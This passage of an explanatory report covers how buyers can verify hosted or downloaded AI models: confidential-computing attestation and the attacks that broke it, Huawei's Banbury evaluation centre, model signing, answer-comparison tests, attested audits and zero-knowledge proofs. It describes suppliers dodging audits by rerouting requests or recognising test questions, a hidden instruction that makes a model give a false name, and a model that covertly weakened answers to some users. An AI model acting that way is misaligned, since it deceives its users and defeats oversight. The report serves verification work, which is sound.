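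That probably also explains much of the high figure from Schambach and colleagues. They used a small model, which does little arithmetic for each command, and the loss shrank as the server handled more requests at once. The extra security layer they designed caused no measurable loss.

If the ministry needed ten ordinary servers, it could work out how many confidential ones would do the same job:

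servers needed = 10 ÷ (1 − loss)

A 3 per cent loss means 11 servers after rounding up, and a 40 per cent loss means 17. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, so they have some interest in a low figure, but Chrapek and Copik, at ETH Zurich, also found a fairly small loss. The ministry should still test the system at its busiest. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

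The performance loss is larger during training because the chips exchange a great deal of encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 per cent with eight chips. The ministry would face this loss if it trained the model further on Portuguese records.

### What the ministry still has to trust

An attestation report can pass every check and still leave the patients' data exposed if something the system relies on is compromised. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of confidential computing, acknowledges that users must trust AMD, its firmware, the underlying cryptography, and whoever physically hosts the running machine.

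| What the ministry trusts | What could go wrong in Lisbon |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's root key | Someone who controls it certifies a fake chip |
| The approved values | The developer approves a new version that keeps a copy of every record |
| The software's own correctness | The approved program writes patients' names into an error log that the host can read |
| The physical host | A technician opens the server and attaches a device |
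| The connection | The records go to a different machine from the one that passed the check |

The third row is the easiest to overlook. A good report, like a matching hash, shows only which program the server loaded, so the ministry would still need a laboratory to examine the program and the model.

The last row concerns a weakness that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden reported in 2026. When a customer's computer checks a server's report while setting up an encrypted connection, an attacker may be able to divert the connection to a compromised machine without the customer noticing. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The weakness affects products already in use, including the system that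 Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

Some information leaks even when the protection works as designed. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the contents of commands but leaves much of their metadata, such as their status, readable. The timing of some transfers could also reveal their size. The Lisbon host could perhaps learn when the hospitals were busiest, but not what was wrong with the patients.

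### Attacks on the hardware since 2025

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections over the past two years, mostly with physical access to a server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from protected memory. TEE.fail is more serious for the ministry because it works on servers with the current type of memory. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers showed that it also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips, which relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine.

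In September 2026 a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed another physical attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). They report that they could interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD servers, and could also forge attestation reports on Intel servers. The attack uses a device that costs less than $200, and the attacker needs control of the server's software but only brief physical access, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

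Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD servers, needs no physical access. It let a dishonest host read a customer's protected memory and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

| Attack | Physical access | What it defeated | How the makers replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Yes | Protected memory on servers with an older memory type | Outside what the products promise |
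| TEE.fail, 2025 | Yes | Protected memory on current Intel and AMD servers, and Nvidia's attestation | Outside what the products promise |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | No | Protected memory and attestation on AMD servers | AMD issued firmware updates |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Yes | Protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD, and attestation on Intel | Outside what the products promise |

The makers' replies are consistent, since they had always excluded this kind of physical attack. The guide to AMD's system even argues that the new attacks confirm that the exclusion was right. But customers buy confidential computing largely to avoid having to trust the host, which has the easiest physical access. Schambach and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can physically probe a server's memory, and the recent attacks suggest that current hardware can't withstand every such attacker.

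AMD could fix Fabricked with new firmware, and the ministry can refuse to send records to servers without the update. The physical attacks are harder to fix. *TEE Anchor* explains that fully fixing the two from 2025 requires changing the memory encryption inside the processor, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable. SC Media reports that no simple software patch can stop DDRop.

If a report were forged, the ministry might send records to an unprotected server, and the developer could permanently lose control of its weights. The developer might therefore agree to a data centre in Lisbon only if its own staff guarded the machines, and the ministry would then also depend on an American company for physical security.

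*TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they host. The ministry's verifier would accept a report only if a trusted organisation had confirmed that the server was in that organisation's guarded building. A criminal who extracted a key from a second-hand server at home could no longer pass it off as one in Lisbon. The proposal offers little protection against a dishonest hosting company, which would be vouching for its own machines.

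### Who should hold the root of trust

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so American companies would hold every root key in the Lisbon servers. There is little public evidence on whether allied governments would accept this. SC Media notes that confidential computing is prominent in Europe's plans for "sovereign" cloud services, which suggests at least some Europeans would accept it.

Their position is reasonable if they mainly fear the local host. The ministry already trusts Nvidia not to hide anything in its chips, so using Nvidia's root key to check on a Portuguese company requires fairly little additional trust. Attestation is much weaker protection against the American government, which might compel a manufacturer to certify a false key.

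The manufacturers could also halt the service without forging anything. If Nvidia revoked the chips' certificates or stopped supplying approved values, the checks would fail and the servers would get no keys. According to Intel's documentation, Intel's service returns an error instead of a result if Nvidia's service is down. Intel can run a verifier locally, but it still needs approved values and certificate checks from Nvidia.

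The developer would have a simpler "kill switch", because it could refuse to release the key to the weights. An order like the one of June 2026 might require it to do so. The encrypted model would still be in Lisbon, but the ministry couldn't use it after the next restart. One remedy would be a tamper-resistant device at the ministry that held a copy of the key and released it only to servers that passed the check. The developer would then have to trust the device and the ministry's guards.

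Allies have at least four ways to reduce their dependence on a single American root:

| Option | What the ministry would gain | What would still depend on the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Several roots | A forger would have to defeat or compel two companies | Nvidia's chips would still need Nvidia's root |
| Open firmware | Its experts could read the code and calculate the approved values themselves | The design of the chip |
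| Buyer-held keys | Records would stay locked until its own conditions were met | The honesty of the signed report |
| Independent verifiers | A Portuguese or allied body would judge the evidence | Approved values and certificate checks |

A second root is technically possible. Gu and colleagues describe a separate controller, made by Microchip, that can check an Nvidia chip's firmware before the chip starts. Microchip is American too, so Portugal might prefer a European company for that role. Arm, a British chip designer, has its own system for confidential virtual machines, but a server with an Arm processor and Nvidia graphics chips would still need Nvidia's root.

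Open firmware would probably help most. The ministry can confirm that a chip runs the firmware Nvidia approved, but not what that firmware does. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia had published some of its drivers and verification tools but kept most of the rest closed. They also found that, in confidential mode, the host could still read values from 1,042 of the H100's control fields, and they asked Nvidia what those fields were for. Nvidia has little reason to open its firmware for one health ministry. A group of allied governments would have a better chance if they made open firmware a condition of purchase, and a shared standard could sensibly include that requirement.

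The ministry could start on the other two options without waiting for Nvidia. It could run its own verifier, or ask Portugal's cybersecurity agency to do so, and keep the key to the records on its own premises. Birkholz and colleagues also describe owners who vouch only for devices they own, instead of accepting every device a manufacturer has made. When the servers arrived, ministry staff could record each one's identity and accept reports only from those machines. *TEE Anchor* proposes something similar, but here the ministry would vouch for the machines itself instead of relying on the host's word.

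### If the host state itself might cheat

This assumes that the Portuguese state wants the system to work. Other agreements might have to account for the possibility that a government cheats. Suppose several countries promised to run only safety-tested models in their largest data centres, and one of them had a data centre with 20,000 AI chips. Its government could order the host, the local technicians and the intelligence services to help hide a violation, and would have unlimited physical access.

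Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine this situation in a working paper for RAND, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They list four things that the other countries would have to establish:

- The declared models and their outputs came from the declared code and data.
- Those models pass the required tests.
- The known data centres aren't doing other work as well.
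- There are no hidden data centres.

Remote attestation helps most with the first two. Even a perfect report about one server reveals nothing about an undeclared server in the next building. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four points by itself:

| Layer | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | A signed record of what each chip ran | The state has the chips and can attack them |
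| Devices that tap the network | A sample of the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | An estimate of how much computing took place | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
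| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts that reveal a violation | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence that doesn't need the state's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues doubt that the first layer would be enough with today's chips. Recent physical attacks, most of which came after they wrote, support their view. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

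Devices outside the chips avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to existing servers. Suppose the declared work in the hypothetical data centre needs 14,000 chips, but the power meters suggest that all 20,000 are busy. Inspectors would want to know what the other 6,000 were doing. If the meters were accurate only to within 5 per cent, however, the state could still hide work on about 1,000 chips.

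The inspectors could also rerun random parts of the declared work on computers that both sides had secured, and check whether the results roughly matched. The host state would worry that a foreign sensor could be a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest that all sides use the same simple, published design, scan the devices, and take apart a random sample.

The layers that depend on people are closest to ready, because governments already run whistleblower programmes and interview staff. A large violation would probably need many accomplices. OpenAI, for instance, credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. Baker and colleagues warn that this evidence will weaken as AI does more of the engineering and fewer people know what is going on. They also say that states will probably be able to evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

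The six layers are meant for thousands of chips running for months, so most would be excessive for the ministry's few servers in Lisbon. Two inexpensive measures could still help against a dishonest host. The ministry could install tamper-evident cameras over the server racks and give technicians a confidential way to report anyone who opened a server without permission. Both would address physical access to the servers, which attestation does not verify.

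## Checking that the model delivered is the model that was tested

A laboratory's findings help a foreign buyer only if they apply to the product the buyer receives. Britain spent a decade trying to check this for telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and found it hard even with access to Huawei's source code. For AI, the check is easier when the buyer downloads the weights and harder when the model stays on the supplier's servers.

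### The Huawei centre in Banbury

In November 2010 Huawei opened a Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed high-level British security clearance, and the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, had the final say over which products they examined. The staff could read Huawei's source code, the instructions its programmers had written. An oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, published an annual report.

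Phone companies install binaries, the files that run on their equipment. A program called a compiler produces these from source code, and Huawei compiled its binaries in China. If someone there had added a back door before compiling, or had simply used a different version of the code, the staff in Banbury would have inspected source code that didn't match the installed binaries.

The usual remedy is a reproducible build, a process that always produces the same binary from the same source code. The supplier hands over all the code and the tools it used, and the inspectors build the binary themselves and compare it with the one in use. Ideally the two binaries have the same hash. The British settled for "binary equivalence", which allowed differences that were easy to explain, such as a date stamp.

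The first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's staff sent Banbury only part of the code, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei promised the full code and tools in December 2016. The centre later produced a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions they didn't have.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) said the board could not be confident that the code the centre had read was the code running in British networks. It attributed this to Huawei's build process, in which the computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, many tools were badly out of date, and some compilers could give different results from the same code.

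By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds. But Huawei had done this as a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted it would last. Huawei had also supplied five versions of its 5G base station software to four operators, so the centre had to examine each version separately.

The board gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks, partly because of the matching problem but also because the code was poor. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, which the NCSC attributed to bad engineering rather than Chinese state interference. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and Huawei's repair added a command that could switch off other protections. Huawei had fixed those flaws by the time of the *Annual Report 2021* (2021), but the board still saw no overall improvement in quality.

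American sanctions then delayed some of the centre's purchases of testing tools and led Huawei to replace American components with others that the centre had to analyse from scratch. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared it could no longer provide enough assurance about them. The same month, the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from British 5G networks by 2027.

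### Signing a downloaded model

The Banbury method doesn't transfer well to AI models. Another laboratory can't normally rebuild a large model's weights from "source", because it would need all the training data and a huge amount of computing power, and small differences in the calculations would still produce different weights. But a buyer who downloads the weights has less need for a rebuild, because a laboratory can test the same file the buyer will run.

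Suppose the Danish tax agency downloads an American model to answer taxpayers' letters. Besides the weights, the download includes a settings file, a tokenizer that splits text into pieces the model can process, and often a template with standing instructions. An attacker could leave the weights unchanged and add a line to the template telling the model that home-office costs are always deductible.

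Model signing can protect the whole package. The supplier signs a "manifest" that lists the hash of every file. The agency checks the signature, recomputes the hashes, and rejects the package if any file is missing, altered or extra. If the laboratory signs the same manifest, the agency can confirm separately that the supplier released this package and that the laboratory tested it.

A bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a product. For ordinary software, it lists each component, its version and its supplier. For an AI model, it can also list the base model, the training datasets and any later training. If researchers found that someone had planted false examples in a public dataset, the agency could look up whether its model had been trained on that dataset.

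Huawei's software showed why such lists are useful. According to the 2019 report, one version of its 4G base station software contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and 304 partial copies of others. A later version had far fewer copies but still included code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. An automated inventory could have caught the full copies, though it might have missed fragments Huawei had modified.

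A bill of materials is weaker evidence than a signature. The agency can check every file in the package against its hash, but it has to take the supplier's word that the list of datasets is complete.

The software that runs the model also affects its answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to several hosting services and to their own copies of the same models, with randomness switched off. The hosted answers never exactly matched those from their own copies. A careful laboratory would therefore record the software and settings it used, and the agency would use the same ones.

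### Comparing a hosted model's answers

If the agency uses a hosted model, it has no file to hash, but it can compare the service's answers with those from a copy it trusts.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run their own copies. They tested 31 endpoints, each of which was one company's hosted version of one model. In the main test, they asked each endpoint to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia and collected about ten answers per passage. They compared two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same character, then calculated a distance:

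distance = average match within the trusted answers + average match within the hosted answers − 2 × average match between the two groups

Suppose two trusted answers match in 120 positions on average, two hosted answers match in 140, and a trusted answer and a hosted answer match in 100. The distance is 120 + 140 − 2 × 100 = 60. If both groups came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To judge whether chance could explain a distance of 60, the researchers can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups are at least that far apart.

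The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, and each audit cost less than $1. Some endpoints were as far from Meta's weights as a different model would be. The test couldn't show why. A host might have compressed the weights to save money (quantization), changed a setting or made a programming mistake. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and said that no company they tested saw the work before publication.

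Cai and colleagues then studied how a dishonest supplier could avoid detection. If the supplier sent only a fifth of requests to a compressed copy, a test like Gao's did no better than chance. The supplier could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model. Asking the model its name did not help, because a hidden instruction could make it give a false name.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test meant to make cheating harder, in which an auditor asks an everyday question many times and counts the one-word answers. The questions look like ordinary use, so a supplier can't easily give them special treatment. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examines false alarms. Its test flagged a different model 78 per cent of the time and a small change in the same model's randomness only 8 per cent of the time. But it also flagged the same model 61 per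 cent of the time when only the amount of reasoning had changed. The estimated size of the change was much smaller in those cases, so an auditor should check both the size and the alarm.

The highest failure rates come from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services used in 187 research papers, often by authors in places where the official services are unavailable. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. These results are weak evidence of what a large American exporter would do, but a hospital that bought access through a local middleman would have good reason to run such a test.

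A closed model is harder to check because nobody outside the supplier has a trusted copy. The tax agency could still ask the service a few hundred questions on the day the laboratory tests it, save the answers, and repeat the questions every month. Comparing the answers would help the agency notice a change, though it wouldn't show that the supplier had been honest on the first day.

### Changes behind the same name

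A model's name doesn't determine which version a customer gets. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually flattering, then withdrew the update within four days. The name never changed, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o a week earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still held.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's own version information is enough to confirm which model a customer is getting. OpenAI's older interface returns a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that produced an answer. Over two months, the researchers sent the same question 11,600 times to each of six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, even the dated names, which are supposed to refer to one fixed version. A new code may mean only that the request reached a different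 kind of server, but the customer can't tell such a change from an important one. OpenAI is also retiring the codes.

In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed a change that customers could not have detected from individual answers. Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out that, according to its documentation, Fable 5 would recognise requests about developing frontier AI models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. Researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic apologised within days. It said flagged requests would now visibly go to its older Opus 4.8 model, as requests about hacking and biology already did (WinBuzzer, 2026).

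Anyone could read about the limits, but a user who received a poor answer couldn't know whether Anthropic had weakened it. A laboratory that tested Fable 5 on 5,000 medical questions would probably never have triggered the rule.

Even visible switching complicates testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that the testing company Artificial Analysis found Opus 4.8 had answered about 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index, and included those answers in Fable 5's score. If Fable 5 got 80 per cent of its own tasks right and Opus 4.8 got 60 per cent of the rest, the combined score would be 78.4 per cent. That score is fair for a customer buying the whole service, but it doesn't measure Fable 5 alone.

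### Running the test inside protected hardware

Remote attestation can also tie a test result to a particular model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how to run a whole safety test this way. In the Danish example it could work as follows:

1. The supplier loads its encrypted weights onto a protected server, and the laboratory loads its encrypted questions and grading program.
2. The hardware reports the hashes of all three. If both sides accept the report, they release their keys.
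3. The server runs the test. The laboratory never sees the weights, and the supplier never sees the questions.
4. The hardware signs the score together with the hashes, and a public registry publishes them.
5. When the tax agency later uses the service, its software asks the server for a fresh report and compares the hash of the weights with the one in the registry.

The researchers built a prototype and tested it on Llama 3.1. Anyone can download that model, so the test showed that the method runs but not that a company with valuable secrets would agree to it.

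Speed should not be a serious obstacle. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one H100 chip, with and without protection. Protection reduced output by about 3 per cent when the server handled 64 requests at once and by 15 per cent when it handled one at a time. At a 15 per cent reduction, a ten-hour test would take just under 12 hours.

It matters which parts of the system the hashes cover. Fable 5's hidden limits would not have changed a hash of the weights if Anthropic had applied them through separate software. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore count hidden instructions, filters, search tools and serving software as part of the system that a test result refers to.

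| What happens after the test | Hash of the weights alone | Comparison of answers | Attestation of the whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier switches to a smaller model | Shows it | Usually shows it | Shows it |
| The supplier sends a fifth of requests to a compressed copy | Shows it, if every server has to report | Probably misses it | Shows it, if every server has to report |
| The supplier adds a hidden rule that weakens some answers | Misses it | Misses it unless a question triggers the rule | Shows that something has changed |

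Suppliers adjust their filters often, and each adjustment would break the match between a report on the whole service and the registry. Separate hashes for the weights, filters and instructions would let the laboratory repeat only the tests that a change might affect.

Attested audits also have the weaknesses of the hardware. Someone who could forge an attestation report could forge a safety score as well.

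### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing the secret numbers used in it. It doesn't depend on trusted hardware. The supplier publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. For each answer, the supplier produces a proof that the committed weights generated that answer from the question asked. The tax agency can check the proof without seeing the weights.

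A language model does its calculations in a series of layers, and *NanoZK* (2026) shows how to prove each layer separately. The supplier publishes these proofs with a hash of the output each layer passes to the next, so it can't skip or replace a layer. Many machines can work on the proofs at the same time.

A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. The first figure in the table comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the others from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

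| What the supplier proves | Size of the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One run, with a system called zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds, and about 2 more to check |
| One pass through the model | 13 billion weights | Close to 15 minutes |
| Complete answers | Not given | One minute for every 86 to 174 tokens |
| One step of extra training | 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |

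At the third rate, a 300-token letter would take about 2 to 3.5 minutes to prove. If the tax agency sent 10,000 such letters a day, the supplier would need 12 to 25 machines running around the clock to produce the proofs. The models in the table are also small. The largest Llama model of 2024 had 405 billion weights, about 31 times as many as the largest one here.

Spot checks would cost much less. The supplier could commit to all 10,000 answers each evening, and the agency could then ask for proof of 100 picked at random. If the supplier had used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of the letters, the agency would have about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of missing this on a given day, but less than a one in 1,000 chance (0.99^700) of missing it over a week. The supplier must commit to the answers before it learns which ones the agency has picked, or it could run the right model for those alone.

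Other designs spot-check the model's internal workings, giving up some certainty for speed. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the supplier commits to a record of the model's internal activity, and the checker then opens random parts of it. A supplier could fake a genuine record only by running the genuine model, so cheating would save it no money. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to a run.

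Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually support a bill of materials too, by showing that a model came from the declared training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for models of 125 million to 13 billion weights. The supplier would commit to the released weights once and could reuse that commitment in later audits. However, the estimates add up timings of individual operations on artificial data, so they don't show that a supplier could prove a full training run.

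For now, protected hardware is more practical for a large hosted model, provided the buyer accepts the chip maker's root key. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense for small models, spot checks, or buyers who don't trust any available chip maker.

### What deeper checks expose

The tax agency would learn most from a full copy of the weights and filters. The supplier has good reasons to refuse, since a thief could steal the weights from the agency and an attacker could study the filters for gaps. Among checks that give partial access, those that reveal more to the buyer usually also reveal more to a thief or a competitor.

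Log probabilities are a model's estimates of how likely each possible next word is. Even slight compression of the model changes them, and Cai and colleagues found them the most sensitive software check. But several large suppliers removed or restricted one feature of their services after researchers showed that outsiders could use it to reconstruct the full set of probabilities and learn about the model's internal structure. The fast protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also reveals information about the model, because each spot check gives the buyer a small part of the weights. This would do little harm over a few checks but might over a million.

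Secrecy can also protect a safeguard. Fable 5's hidden limits applied to suspected copying by distillation, according to WinBuzzer. A copier who knew which answers Anthropic had weakened could discard them and keep the rest. But the secrecy also harmed honest researchers, who couldn't tell whether a poor answer was the model's best or had been deliberately weakened.

Auditors also need to conceal their tests. Ristea and Mavroudis say that outside testers should make their questions look like ordinary traffic and spread them over many accounts and locations, so that the supplier can't prepare for them.

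The Banbury centre managed the conflict by restricting access. The source code stayed in a building that Huawei owned, and both Huawei and the British government had approved the building's security. Findings normally went to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. The 2020 report mentions that in 2019 the centre delayed telling Huawei the full details of one serious flaw so that British operators could protect themselves first. The inspectors' list of unfixed flaws was dangerous because an attacker could have used it.

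Allies could use a similar arrangement for hidden filters. The supplier would publish only a hash of its rules, so customers could see when the rules changed. Cleared staff at a few government institutes would read the rules and tell buyers whether a change affected their use. This would not satisfy a buyer who distrusts all those governments, but it would have alerted customers to a new hidden limit without showing copiers how it worked.

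### A verified result from a bad test

The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that linking source code to a binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". Matching eight builds to their source code showed that the centre had read the right code, but much of that code was bad.

An AI audit can fail in the same way. Suppose the registry contains a signed result showing that the Danish agency's model answered 940 of 1,000 tax questions correctly. The agency can verify which model was tested, that nobody altered the questions or the grading program, and that the count is right. But if every question was about people with ordinary jobs, the agency can learn very little from the score about how the model will advise the self-employed. The grading program might also accept wrong answers, and a hash of it would show only that the supplier and the laboratory had agreed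 to use it. Graders often disagree even about the same answer.

A supplier can also choose which results people see. It might run ten valid, attested tests and publish only the best three. The registry could prevent this by requiring suppliers to register every test before it begins and to publish the result or explain its absence.

If the test questions are secret, the tax agency can't see what they leave out. It could send two experienced tax inspectors to read them at the laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. The inspectors might notice within an hour that none of the questions cover the self-employed, a gap that no signature or proof would reveal.
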